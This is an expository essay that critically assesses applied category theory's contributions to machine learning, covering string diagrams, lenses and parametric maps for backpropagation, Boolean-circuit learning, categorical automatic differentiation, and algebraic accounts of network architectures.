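# What applied category theory has delivered for machine learning and AI verification

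## Categories, string diagrams, and what counts as a result

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by how they relate to one another rather than by what they consist of. It dates from 1945 and grew up inside pure mathematics. Applied category theory uses it to study electrical circuits, databases, epidemics, quantum computers and machine learning. All of these can be described as parts joined together, and the theory is about which parts can be joined, when two ways of joining them give the same result, and how much an engineer can learn about the whole from the parts. The last question matters for AI safety because nobody can check a very large system all at once, so it would help a great deal to check its parts and the connections between them. How much category theory has contributed to this, or to machine learning, is disputed, and some of the harshest assessments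 come from its own practitioners.

### The basic definitions

For example, a program might have to decide which of two weather stations had the hotter day. Each station keeps a text log of temperatures in Fahrenheit. The program has three steps: *read* takes a log and returns the day's high in Fahrenheit, *convert* turns Fahrenheit into Celsius, and *compare*, which is written for Celsius, takes two temperatures and returns a verdict.

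A category consists of objects and arrows between them, also called morphisms. Here the objects are the types of data (Log, Fahrenheit, Celsius, Verdict) and the morphisms are the processing steps. If $f$ is a morphism from $A$ to $B$ and $g$ is a morphism from $B$ to $C$, the category must contain their composite $f;g$ from $A$ to $C$, meaning "first $f$, then $g$". In the example, *read*;*convert* is a morphism from Log to Celsius, while *convert*;*read* does not exist, because a Celsius temperature is not a log. Grouping must make no difference, so $(f;g);h = f;(g;h)$, and every object $A$ must have an identity morphism $id_A$ that does nothing, so $id_A;f = f = f;id_B$. The definition requires nothing else, so morphisms need not be functions and can be random processes or moves in a game.

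The step *compare* needs two inputs at once, and a bare category has no way to put things side by side. A monoidal category adds one. It has an operation $\otimes$ that pairs objects ($A \otimes B$ is "an $A$ and a $B$") and runs morphisms in parallel, along with a unit object that stands for no data at all. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, list the laws, of which the interchange law does most of the work:

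$$(f \otimes g);(h \otimes k) = (f;h) \otimes (g;k)$$

For the weather stations, the left side reads both logs and then converts both temperatures. The right side processes each station from start to finish, independently of the other. The law makes these the same morphism. If the category also lets two wires swap places, it is symmetric.

A string diagram draws such an expression from left to right, with a box for each step and a wire for each type. Two wires labelled Log enter on the left, one above the other. Each runs into its own *read* box, comes out labelled Fahrenheit, runs into its own *convert* box and comes out labelled Celsius. The two Celsius wires then enter a single *compare* box, and one wire labelled Verdict leaves on the right. Both sides of the interchange law produce this same picture. Saunders Mac Lane's coherence theorem guarantees that leaving out the brackets is harmless,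 and the working rule is that only the connections matter. The drawing is therefore exact algebra, and in one respect it is more explicit than a formula. As Piedeleu and Zanasi point out, $f(g(x), g(x))$ leaves open whether a machine runs $g$ once and copies the answer or copies $x$ and runs $g$ twice. A diagram has to show one or the other, which matters if $g$ takes a lot of computation.

A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition. It sends objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms, with $F(f;g) = F(f);F(g)$ and $F(id_A) = id_{F(A)}$. Programmers constantly use the functor List, which sends the type Celsius to lists of Celsius temperatures, and sends *convert* to the step that converts every entry of a list. By the functor law, reading every log in a list and then converting every result gives the same answer as reading and converting each log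 in a single pass.

A natural transformation $\alpha$ relates two functors $F$ and $G$ that start and end in the same categories. It consists of a morphism $\alpha_A$ from $F(A)$ to $G(A)$ for every object $A$, such that $F(f);\alpha_B = \alpha_A;G(f)$ for every morphism $f$ from $A$ to $B$. Reversing a list is an example, with List as both functors. Converting every entry and then reversing the list gives the same result as reversing first and then converting, because reversal doesn't depend on what the entries are.

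A monad is a functor $T$ from a category to itself with two natural transformations, one that wraps a value ($A$ to $T(A)$) and one that flattens two layers into one ($T(T(A))$ to $T(A)$). Wrapping and then flattening must change nothing, and the order of flattening three layers must not affect the result. Lists satisfy these rules, with wrapping producing a one-entry list. Probability distributions do too, which makes monads useful in machine learning. Suppose someone picks with equal probability between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a fair one. This choice is a distribution over distributions, and flattening it gives a single distribution with a 70% chance of heads.

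### What composes and what need not

The word "compositional" comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional view that the meaning of a complex expression is determined by the meanings of its constituents and how they are combined. Similarly, a property of a system is compositional if one can compute it for the whole from its values for the parts and the way they fit together. Output type is compositional because the composite $f;g$ returns whatever type $g$ returns, so a compiler can check a program of a million steps by checking each connection between steps. Stability may not be compositional, since two devices that are each stable on their own can produce growing oscillations when each feeds the other.

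Two similar measures of running time can differ in whether they are compositional. Total work, the sum of the seconds each box in the weather diagram takes, is compositional. It is a functor into a category with a single object, whose morphisms are numbers and whose composition is addition. Elapsed time, recorded as a single number per box, is not compositional under the natural rule of adding in sequence and taking the larger in parallel. If reading takes one second and converting takes three at the first station, and the reverse at the second, then applying the rule station by station gives the larger of 1+3 and 3+1, which is 4. Applying it stage by stage gives 3+3, which is 6. The same diagram gets two different answers, which violates the interchange law. Recording a table of delays for each box, with one entry from each input wire to each output wire, fixes this because such tables do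 compose.

*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), the field's standard introduction, opens with an even smaller failure. Its "system" is a record of who is in contact with whom among three people. One health authority knows that the first person has met the second, and another knows that the second has met the third. If asked whether infection can pass from the first person to the third, each authority correctly answers no from its own record. Merging the two records changes the answer to yes. Fong and Spivak call this a generative effect, and the only remedy is again a more detailed observation, one that keeps track of the second person.

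Failures of this kind are common in engineering. *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory* (Hedges, 2022) defines a behaviour of a joined system as emergent if no matching pair of behaviours of its parts accounts for it. One example is a path through a network that crosses from one half to the other, doubles back and crosses again. In real systems, high-frequency signals jump between components that sit close together on a board, even though no wire in the logical design connects them. Catastrophic failures also spread through connections that the diagram of boxes and wires leaves out.

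When a property does compose, the gain is large. Myers (2026) observes in *Compositionality via 2-algebra* that analyses of complex systems often scale very poorly with size, whereas Hedges notes that a functor normally gives a divide-and-conquer algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the size of the system. Much of applied category theory consists of finding out which properties compose, and what extra information would make the others compose.

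### From a blog question to a field

In *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, a post on the blog The n-Category Café, Corfield (2007) relayed a reader's question about whether category theory might prove useful in machine learning. He saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough and no approach that was sure to succeed. He thought the most promising route was through probability, because Bayesian statisticians already work with distributions over distributions, which suits the monad above. Two years later a commenter on the same page wrote that category theory looked like "a solution in search of problems". By 2021 there was enough work for Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson (2021) to write a survey, also titled *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, covering learning by gradients, probability, and learning that respects symmetries. They conceded that these three strands were largely disjoint, which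 weakens the case for category theory as a unifying theory, and that researchers had done very little on whether the generalised algorithms converge.

The field has grown quickly since. Crescenzi (2024), in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, planned a general survey on the model of the 2021 one but gave up because there was too much to cover. Jia, Peng and colleagues (2024) updated the 2021 survey in *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning*. They added a fourth strand based on topos theory, a more abstract branch, while granting that its practical applicability is still debated. Some of the work now appears in mainstream venues. The references of *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) include a position paper from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and a 2025 article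 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A position paper argues for a programme, so its acceptance is better evidence of interest than of results. The wider field is tiny by the standards of machine learning. In March 2026 Wolchover, in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, counted more than 100 mathematicians, an annual conference, a journal, an institute and a research programme with UK government money.

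### The charge of renaming, and the reply

The standing objection is that category theory gives new names to what people already know. Nicodemus (2023), in *Category theory is just a language*, raised it with fellow category theorists on their own forum, supposing that they had all at some point read an enthusiastic reformulation and wondered what the point was. Matteo Capucci, who works in the applied field, argued as devil's advocate that a better language must let people say things that nobody said before and that interest speakers of the old one. He added that little applied work, including his own, clearly meets both conditions. Much of it says something new, but about problems that the field it is applied to does not currently care about.

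The second part of the objection is that applying category theory takes a lot of time and expertise. John Baez, one of the field's founders and best-known advocates, said in a 2024 thread, Downes's *ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)*, that it took ten years to get to where he could help people make useful software with category theory, and that this needed a team with epidemiology experts willing to put in years of their own. Baez also knew of people who had read the textbooks hoping to apply them to their work and found they couldn't. Generality can also do harm. In the same thread, Ryan Wisnesky, of the database company Conexus, recalled that a program that used a functor to move data between databases turned the entries Alice, Bob and Charlie into 1, 2 and 3 on its first run. Category theory treats any two three-element sets as interchangeable, so the output was mathematically correct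 but useless to anyone who wanted the names.

The first part of practitioners' reply is that a shared language exposes errors. Baez's example, which Wolchover reports, is a modeller who types "35" into ordinary software that does not record whether this means dollars, people or doses of a drug. Similarly, in the weather program, *read* cannot be wired straight into *compare* because their types do not match. This is true, but ordinary typed programming languages catch such mistakes every day, and their users need not know what a category is. A defender can answer that those languages owe some of their design to category theory, and even Nicodemus counts programming languages among its established successes, but that credit is for older work.

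The other part, that results transfer from one field to another, seems to me the stronger.

Piedeleu and Zanasi show that electrical circuits and Petri nets (diagrams of concurrent processes) can be built from the same elementary components, so an equation proved about the components applies to both. Their most convincing example is the ZX-calculus, a language of string diagrams that generalises quantum circuits. State-of-the-art methods for shortening quantum circuits are based on it, and quantum computing companies use it. This refutes the claim that string diagrams can only redescribe what is already known, although nothing in machine learning was as well established when they wrote.

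Baez argues more generally in Nicodemus's thread that two languages can express the same things without being equally good for every task, which is why programmers do not write everything in machine code. On this view, much of applied category theory is toolmaking, and tools should be judged by what people can do with them.

### Four grades of result

These arguments run together several different kinds of achievement, and it helps to grade them.

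A *restatement* describes a known thing in categorical terms. *To Describe or Construct Statistical Learning Models Using the Category-theoretical Language* (2026) is a clear example. It uses category theory "merely" as a language for machine learning, and for simplicity it treats a category as a family of objects and leaves out the arrows, so there is nothing to compose. Restatements can help readers who already know category theory learn an unfamiliar subject faster, but specialists in that subject learn nothing new about it from them.

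A *theorem* proves something new. A sensible check, due to Capucci, is whether someone in the old field would have wanted to know the conclusion once it was translated.

A *tool* is a working artefact that someone has compared with an alternative. Software that runs but has not been compared with anything shows only that the mathematics can be implemented. David Egolf, an engineer in the same discussion, described the standard in medical imaging, where a new idea has to yield images at least comparable to those from existing methods.

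*Adoption* means use by people outside the field. The ZX-calculus has been adopted, but StockFlow, an epidemic-modelling package that Baez helped develop, had yet to spread among epidemiologists when Wolchover wrote. Adoption also doesn't prove that the mathematics is good, because people may choose a program for its interface or price.

When a result is more than a restatement, we still have to ask whether someone reached it without categories, or easily could have. Neural networks that respect symmetries are an example. Shiebler and colleagues include them in their survey, but note that many of the researchers who developed them never define a category or a functor and derive the symmetry properties directly. Such work is evidence that the subject suits categorical description, but it doesn't count as something category theory delivered.

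It is often hard to tell from a published paper how much category theory contributed to the result. Cook, in *Applied category theory*, argues that thinking categorically helps people notice symmetries and inconsistencies, after which the category theory may drop out of sight. If so, some of its contributions don't appear in the final paper. It is at least as easy to give category theory too much credit, since an author can add categories afterwards to a result that came from elsewhere. Better evidence is whether others reached the same result by ordinary means, how much effort it took them, and whether the categorical version covers cases that theirs does not. Baez makes this last kind of claim for the epidemiology software. He allows that one could write code by hand to subdivide the population in one particular sort of model, but says that a single categorical construction does it for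 a very wide class of models at once.

In Downes's thread, Nicodemus asked for more scrutiny of category theory in machine learning and engineering than in topology or programming languages, arguing that there is already plenty of evidence that it works in those older areas.

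## Backpropagation as composition of two-way maps

Backpropagation is a natural starting point for applying category theory to machine learning because it works one part at a time. A neural network makes a prediction, and a loss function measures the error. Backpropagation then works back through the layers to find how fast the loss changes with each weight, or adjustable number, in the network. An optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Values go forwards through each layer and corrections come back, so a categorical account needs morphisms that run both ways.

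### Lenses and parametric maps

Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, use lenses for this. A lens from a pair of objects $(A, A')$ to a pair $(B, B')$ consists of two maps:

$$f : A \to B \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^* : A \times B' \to A'$$

The forward map $f$ turns an input into an output. The backward map $f^*$ takes the original input, together with feedback about the output, and returns feedback about the input. If a second lens $(g, g^*)$ goes from $(B, B')$ to $(C, C')$, the forward maps compose in the ordinary way, and the backward map of the composite is

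$$(f;g)^*(a, c') = f^*\big(a,\; g^*(f(a),\, c')\big)$$

The backward map of the composite of $f\colon A \to B$ and $g\colon B \to C$ first runs $f$ to compute the input to $g$. It then uses $g^*$ to turn feedback about $C$ into feedback about $B$, and $f^*$ to turn that into feedback about $A$.

This is the chain rule. For a smooth function $f$, let $J_f(a)$ be its Jacobian at $a$, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input, and define $f^*(a, v) = J_f(a)^T v$. In calculus, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of $f;g$ as $J_g(f(a))\,J_f(a)$. Transposing a product reverses its order, so

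$$(f;g)^*(a, v) = J_f(a)^T\, J_g(f(a))^T\, v = f^*\big(a,\; g^*(f(a), v)\big)$$

The map that sends each smooth function to the lens made of the function and its transposed derivative is therefore a functor. Because the formula uses the value $f(a)$, the derivatives of the parts alone don't determine the derivative of a composite. As with elapsed time in the weather program, the solution is to keep more information, here the function itself. Training software therefore has to store the intermediate values in memory, or recompute them, for the backward pass.

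The Para construction treats weights as a separate input. A morphism from $A$ to $B$ in Para is a parameter object $P$ together with a map $P \otimes A \to B$. Composing two morphisms keeps the parameters of both, just as a two-layer network has the weights of both layers. Weight sharing is represented by copying one parameter to each place that uses it. A parametric lens is a lens with such a parameter, so its backward map returns feedback for the parameter as well as for the input.

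### One training step

Take the smallest possible network, $y = wx$, with $w = 3$ and $x = 2$. The target is 5 and the loss is the squared error, $(y - 5)^2$. One step of training with a step size of 0.1 produces these numbers:

| Number | Part of the lens |
|---|---|
| 3 | the parameter $w$ |
| 2 | the input $x$ |
| 6 | the model's forward output, $3 \times 2$ |
| 5 | the target, which is the parameter of the loss |
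| 1 | the loss's forward output, $(6-5)^2$ |
| 2 | the loss's feedback about the prediction, $2 \times (6-5)$ |
| 4 | the model's feedback for $w$, $2 \times x$ |
| 6 | the model's feedback for $x$, $2 \times w$ |
| 2.6 | the optimiser's backward output, $3 - 0.1 \times 4$ |

With the new weight the prediction is 5.2 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.04. Nothing uses the feedback for $x$ here, but if an earlier layer had produced $x$, that 6 would be all the feedback the earlier layer needed. (Cruttwell and colleagues halve the squared error, as many textbooks do, which would make the gradient for $w$ 2 instead of 4.)

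### What "Backprop as Functor" proves

*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) gave the first categorical treatment of the whole training process. It shows how to join an algorithm that learns functions from $A$ to $B$ to another that learns functions from $B$ to $C$. The training data for the joined system consists of inputs in $A$ and targets in $C$, so the first algorithm has no targets in $B$. The paper therefore adds a "request" to each learner, a rule that takes the current input and target and returns a replacement input. This replacement serves as the target for the preceding learner. Each learner also has a set of parameters, a function to run, and a rule for updating the parameters. With requests included, learners form a symmetric monoidal category.

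"Backprop as Functor" proves that gradient descent is a functor from differentiable parametric maps to learners. Composing two networks and then applying gradient descent gives the same update rule as applying gradient descent to each network and then composing the learners.

The step size can be any fixed positive number, but the conditions on the loss are stricter. The total loss must be a sum of differentiable errors $e(x, y)$, one per output. For each prediction $x_0$, the function that sends a target $y$ to the slope $\frac{\partial e}{\partial x}(x_0, y)$ must also be invertible. Squared error qualifies because its slope is $2(x_0 - y)$, which can be solved for $y$. The Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, does not qualify because its slope is constant once the error is large. Fong and colleagues need invertibility because their learners pass back targets instead of derivatives,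 and they use the inverse function to convert a derivative into a target.

Fong and colleagues interpret the request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. For the small network above, their formula gives a request of $x - w(wx - 5) = 2 - 3 = -1$. With that input, the prediction would be −3 and the loss would rise from 1 to 64. The theorem still holds because it establishes only that updates compose, not that they reduce the loss.

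Cruttwell and colleagues object that nothing in *Backprop as Functor* justifies the invertibility condition and that machine learning practice does not require it. They also found what they call a small mistake in the theorem. Fong and colleagues treat two parametric maps as equal if a differentiable change of parameter turns one into the other, but gradient descent can update the two maps differently. Suppose we write the weight above as $w = 2v$, so that $v$ starts at 1.5. The gradient for $v$ is 8, so a step of 0.1 takes $v$ to 0.7, and $w$ ends up at 1.4 instead of 2.6. The repair is to stop treating the two maps as equal and to record the change of parameter as separate data.

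### Losses and optimisers as further lenses

In the framework that Cruttwell and colleagues introduced in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), layers pass back derivatives, so nothing has to be inverted. The loss is another parametric map, composed after the model, with the target as its parameter. The learning rate is a lens placed after the loss, and it turns the loss into the first value passed back. In the example, this value is −0.1. The loss and the model multiply it by their derivatives to give −0.4, which the optimiser then only has to add to 3.

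An optimiser is a lens attached to the parameter wire. For plain gradient descent, its forward map passes the weight on unchanged. Other optimisers also store information from earlier steps. Nesterov momentum, for example, stores the last change to the weight and runs the network as if part of that change had been repeated. After the step above, the weight is 2.6 and the last change is −0.4, so with a momentum setting of 0.9 the forward map passes the network $2.6 - 0.36 = 2.24$. Cruttwell and colleagues say that practitioners usually handle this look-ahead in ad hoc ways, whereas it has an obvious place in a lens. They fit Adagrad and Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight, into the same form.

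Putting the same optimiser on the input wire gives "deep dreaming", which holds a trained network fixed and changes an image until the network detects something in it, such as a cat, more strongly. In the example, a step of 0.1 against the input's gradient of 6 moves $x$ from 2 to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 0.64. Fong and colleagues had likened their requests to dreaming, but an optimiser on the input wire is a better account of it. Placing a descending and an ascending optimiser side by side gives the training rule for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and the other is trained to detect them.

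This is tidy but mostly a restatement, since every optimiser on the list already existed. Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a small Python library in which a user builds a model by composing lenses and gets the gradient automatically. They trained the same classifier of handwritten digits in their library and in Keras, a mainstream framework, and reached comparable accuracy. This shows that the library is correct, but not that it has an advantage, because Keras users don't write gradient code either. Crescenzi describes the lens framework as able to challenge established tools, but comparable accuracy on a beginner's benchmark is far too little evidence for that claim.

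### Learning without calculus

The framework is more plausibly novel in settings without real numbers. A reverse derivative category, which Robin Cockett and colleagues defined in 2019, is a category in which every morphism $f : A \to B$ comes with another, $R[f] : A \times B \to A$, that obeys seven axioms. None of the axioms involves limits or slopes, and one is the chain rule in the lens form above. Cruttwell and colleagues show that a training step needs only the first five axioms, since the last two concern derivatives of derivatives. Any category that satisfies those five therefore has a training algorithm.

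Smooth functions are the standard example, but they exclude some common parts of neural networks. The popular activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, isn't smooth because it has a corner. Cruttwell and colleagues use a further theorem to include it.

*Reverse Derivative Ascent* (Wilson and Zanasi, 2021) applied the idea to Boolean circuits, whose inputs, outputs and parameters are all bits. The practical motive was to train circuits directly, since engineers often train a real-valued network and then compress it into a circuit, which needs less computation to run. In the algorithm, the error is the exclusive-or of the prediction and the target. The reverse derivative turns this error into a list of parameter bits, which the update flips.

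Boolean circuits don't form a reverse derivative category, because two equal circuits can have different derivatives. For example, the circuit "$x$ and $x$" is the same as $x$, but written as polynomials over the two-element number system, they are $x^2$ and $x$, whose derivatives are 0 and 1. Wilson and Zanasi get around this by differentiating only "safe" circuits, in which no single input can reach both sides of the same AND gate. They prove that every circuit has a safe equivalent. But joining two safe circuits can produce an unsafe one, so a method based on composition can't assume that a circuit is safe because its parts are.

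Wilson and Zanasi ran two small experiments. The first used the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers of three species with four measurements each. They rounded every measurement to a single bit, which left only sixteen possible inputs, and trained a circuit that is in effect a lookup table. It was right 98.0% of the time on two species and 73.3% on all three. They reasonably attribute the lower figure to the rounding. The second experiment used only the zeros and ones from MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The circuit learned a 784-bit mask resembling an average zero and reached 99.2% accuracy. Their prototype couldn't yet convert circuits to safe form, so for this experiment they used brute force, flipping each parameter bit in turn to see whether the output changed.

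They ran no baseline. They mention that an existing method for networks with binary weights gets 99.13%, but that result is for all ten digits, and they themselves call the comparison apples-to-oranges. For Iris, an obvious baseline would have been a lookup table that gives the most common species for each of the sixteen patterns. No other lookup table can be more accurate on the data used to count the species. The algorithm is new and does learn something, but on the scale of the previous section it is a tool that has not yet been compared with a baseline.

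### Differentiating programs

Modern frameworks can differentiate whole programs, including ones with branches and loops, using automatic differentiation, which computes a derivative from a function's code. Its two main modes multiply the same chain of Jacobians. Forward mode starts from the input end and needs one pass per input. Reverse mode, called backpropagation when applied to neural networks, starts from the output end and needs one pass per output. Computing the gradient of a single loss with respect to a million weights therefore takes a million passes in forward mode and one in reverse.

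Implementations of reverse mode usually record every operation on a "tape" and then play it backwards, which is hard to reason about and hard to run in parallel. In *The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation*, Elliott (2018) derived the code from a specification instead. Let $D^+$ send a function $f$ to the function that takes $a$ and returns both $f(a)$ and the derivative of $f$ at $a$, where the derivative is a linear map rather than a matrix. The specification requires $D^+$ to be a functor that also respects parallel composition. The value and the derivative need to be computed together, because computing them separately repeats the work of finding $f(a)$, and the repetition multiplies as functions nest. Forward and reverse mode then differ only in how the program represents linear maps. The resulting algorithms use no tape and change no stored data, and Elliott made them available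 to ordinary Haskell programs through a compiler plugin.

Functional languages such as Haskell also have higher-order functions, which take or return other functions. These make it difficult even to state that a derivative is correct, because the usual category of smooth maps has no object that stands for "all functions from $A$ to $B$". *Higher Order Automatic Differentiation of Higher Order Functions* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2021) addresses this for forward mode by using a larger category that has such objects. For each type of data, the proof defines when a thing and its proposed derivative form a valid pair. For real numbers this is the ordinary definition of a derivative, and for functions it means taking valid pairs to valid pairs. An induction shows that every program in the language preserves validity, so a program from numbers to numbers must have the right derivative even if it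 uses higher-order functions internally. *CHAD: Combinatory Homomorphic Automatic Differentiation* (Vákár and Smeding, 2021) extends Elliott's method to a richer language and gives a proof of this kind for reverse mode.

Compiler writers have reason to want these theorems, but category theory wasn't the only way to get such results. Barthe and colleagues proved the forward-mode transformation correct in 2020 using related techniques from programming language theory, and de Vilhena and Pottier had a machine-checked proof for a different style of reverse mode in 2021.

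### Is it fast?

A correct derivative is of limited use if it takes too long to compute. The usual standard for reverse mode is that, for any function, computing a gradient should take at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the function itself. Elliott had written that the preferred version "appears to be quite efficient". Smeding and Vákár (2023) found in *Efficient CHAD* that the basic method does not meet the standard. Each time a variable appears in a program, the derivative code builds a list with an entry for every variable in scope, nearly all of them zero, and later adds these lists together.

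They fixed this with sparse lists and a single running total in place of many separate ones. This left a logarithmic slowdown, which they removed by letting the program overwrite the total in place. Avoiding that kind of mutation had been one of Elliott's selling points. It returns here in a milder form, since the program only ever adds to the total and the order of additions doesn't matter, so parallel execution remains possible. The final bound is

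$$\text{cost of gradient} \;\le\; c' + c \cdot (\text{cost of } f) + c'' \cdot n + c_\varphi \cdot s$$

where $n$ is the number of input variables, $s$ is the size of the feedback that enters at the output, and the constants are the same for all programs. Smeding and Vákár checked the proof in Agda, a proof assistant. Their value for $c$ is 34, but they warn against reading anything into it, because their model charges the same for a multiplication as for allocating memory.

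The original CHAD was even slower on higher-order functions. It splits the derivative of a function into two halves and needs both at every call, so it goes through the function's body twice. If that body calls another function, CHAD goes through the second function's body four times. For $n$ nested functions that only return their input, the program takes time proportional to $n$, but its derivative takes time proportional to $2^n$, which is about a billion for $n = 30$. The fix is closure conversion, a standard compiler technique that turns each function into a self-contained one plus a list of the outside variables it uses. Pearlmutter and Siskind had already used it for this purpose in 2008.

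Smeding and Vákár leave a full proof for arrays and efficient execution on GPUs to future work. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to train a large network, because nearly all large networks are trained on GPUs.

Smeding and Vákár name TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX as the systems that industry uses, but don't trace the design of any of them to this work. TensorFlow and PyTorch both had published descriptions by the end of 2017, before Elliott's paper appeared. Two research languages for array programming, Dex and Futhark, bear the closest resemblance, since they also accumulate gradients in place. Smeding and Vákár call Dex's mechanism similar to theirs, but that isn't evidence of influence, because the underlying idea is a natural one for any compiler writer to think of.

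### What was already there, and what is missing

In 1976 Seppo Linnainmaa was studying how much computation reverse-mode differentiation requires, and in 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues brought backpropagation to the machine learning literature. *Backprop as Functor* came three decades later. Fong and colleagues concede that its first consequence, that one can train a network by passing messages between its parts, is to some extent well known. They also conclude that backpropagation works for any differentiable parametric function, not just neural networks, which would not have surprised anyone who worked on automatic differentiation. The central claim of this literature, that backpropagation composes, is therefore a restatement. Category theory's additions are the axioms that allow learning over bits and the proofs about higher-order programs. Lenses are also used in other subjects, notably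 game theory, and this may prove to be a better argument for them than their use in neural networks.

The account also doesn't address whether training works. In the example, a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.1 takes the weight from 3 to 1.8 and the loss from 1 to 1.96, and further steps make it worse. Every theorem in this section applies to that run as well as to the successful one. Training diverges here for step sizes above 0.25, and this threshold depends on the data. For $x = 3$ it would be about 0.11. In a two-layer network $y = vwx$, the safe step for $w$ depends on $v$, which is changing at the same time, so convergence can't be determined from each layer separately.

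Generalisation, meaning performance on data the network did not train on, is harder to address in this framework. A training step takes in one example or one batch and returns new weights. Its definition does not refer to where the examples came from, so it gives no way even to state that the network will do well on the next one.

In *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, Gavranović (2024) lists scaling laws, the regular improvement of networks with more data and computing power, among the phenomena that deep learning researchers have documented but poorly understand. Gavranović claims that the categorical framework is prescriptive as well as descriptive, in the sense that programmers can implement it directly in a suitable language. The framework does not estimate how much a network would improve if it were ten times larger.

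## Neural network architectures as algebraic structures

The lens framework applies to any differentiable map, so it doesn't help engineers choose a network's architecture, which determines which weights exist, where each one acts, and which must be equal. Engineers often base this choice on a symmetry of the data. For example, a photo of a cat still shows a cat if the cat is further to the left, and renumbering a molecule's atoms doesn't change the molecule. Some category theorists treat such symmetries as a special case of a broader algebraic condition that also covers networks for lists, trees and logic.

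### Two weights instead of four

A map is equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then transforming the output. The smallest interesting case is a linear map on pairs of numbers, where the transformation swaps the two entries. Write the map as a matrix $M$ with four weights and the swap as a matrix $S$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} p & q \\ r & s \end{pmatrix} \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

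Equivariance requires $MS = SM$. Multiplying by $S$ on the right swaps the columns of $M$, and multiplying on the left swaps its rows, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} q & p \\ s & r \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} r & s \\ p & q \end{pmatrix}$$

This forces $r = q$ and $s = p$, so the matrix must have the form $\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$, which has two independent weights instead of four. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, it sends (3, 5) to (11, 13) and (5, 3) to (13, 11). On a ring of 1,000 pixels, with one-pixel shifts instead of the swap, the same calculation reduces a million weights to a thousand. The resulting layer is a convolution, the standard component of image-recognition networks.

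To put this in terms of monads, let $G$ be the group with two elements, $e$ ("do nothing") and $\tau$ ("swap"), and let $T(X) = G \times X$. An element of $T(X)$ is a value paired with an instruction that nobody has carried out yet. Wrapping pairs a value with $e$, and flattening combines two instructions into one. An algebra for the monad is an object $A$ with a morphism $\alpha : T(A) \to A$ that carries the instruction out. It must obey two laws, which here require that doing nothing changes nothing and that two swaps cancel. A homomorphism from $(A, \alpha)$ to another algebra $(B, \beta)$ is a morphism $f : A \to B$ with

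$$\alpha ; f = T(f) ; \beta$$

For the swap, this equation is $MS = SM$ again. So equivariant maps are exactly the homomorphisms between algebras of a group's monad. This is a restatement, since two lines of algebra gave the matrix without a monad.

### From groups to lists

Monads are useful because they cover more than groups do. Every element of a group has an inverse, so groups are a poor fit for typical algorithms, which discard information as they run. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), which set out "categorical deep learning", therefore keeps the homomorphism equation but replaces the group with other structures.

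Their main example is the functor $F(X) = 1 + A \times X$, whose elements are either nothing or an entry of type $A$ together with an $X$. An algebra for $F$ is a starting value $r_0$ in $X$ and a step $r_1 : A \times X \to X$. There are no further laws, because $F$ is only a functor and has no wrapping or flattening to respect. Lists of entries form one such algebra, with the empty list as the starting value and "attach an entry to the front" as the step. A homomorphism $f$ from lists to $X$ must satisfy

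$$f(\text{empty}) = r_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(h \text{ attached to } t) = r_1(h, f(t))$$

Exactly one function does, and functional programmers call it a fold. A basic recurrent network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time and updates a memory, is a fold whose step has trainable weights. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, and each step adds the new entry to half the old memory. For the list (4, 2, 6), written with the newest entry first, the memory becomes 6, then 5, then 6.5. If 8 arrives next, the network can compute the new memory, 11.25, from 8 and 6.5 alone. The second equation guarantees this, much as equivariance guarantees that swapping the input swaps the output. Unlike swapping, though, attaching an entry isn't a symmetry of the list, because it makes the list longer.

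In the same way, a functor for binary trees gives recursive networks, which combine the results from two branches at every fork. Reversing the structure map gives a coalgebra, a morphism $X \to F(X)$, which suits machines that keep running. For example, $X$ can be the state space of a recurrent network that takes an input at each step and returns an output and a new state.

Equations between linear maps produce weight sharing automatically, as with the swap. A recurrent network's step is usually nonlinear, so Gavranović and colleagues move to Para, where weights are a separate input and sharing them means copying them. For example, running the step on three entries uses three copies of one set of weights. In Para, this copying is a morphism between parametric maps. They prove that the extra data their algebras need amounts to a consistent way to copy and delete weights, and conclude that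 recurrent and recursive networks are "lax" algebras, whose equations hold up to a specified change of parameters instead of exactly.

### What it recovers and what it predicts

The new framework includes geometric deep learning, the earlier theory based on groups, which had already derived convolutions and some graph networks from symmetry. It also covers recurrent and recursive networks. But engineers had built all these networks long before, and the link with folds was not new either. Gavranović and colleagues credit Olah with conjecturing it in 2015, in the language of functional programming.

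The predictions are much less definite. Gavranović and colleagues "hypothesise" networks that can learn only well-typed functions, or only verifiably correct arguments. They also "hope" eventually to specify which kinds of argument a network may use to reach its conclusions, which they present as a route to verifiable AI. The main text contains no experiment and no new architecture that someone could train and compare with an old one. It cites two earlier uses of categories (natural graph networks and work on matching networks to algorithms) but reports no measurements from either.

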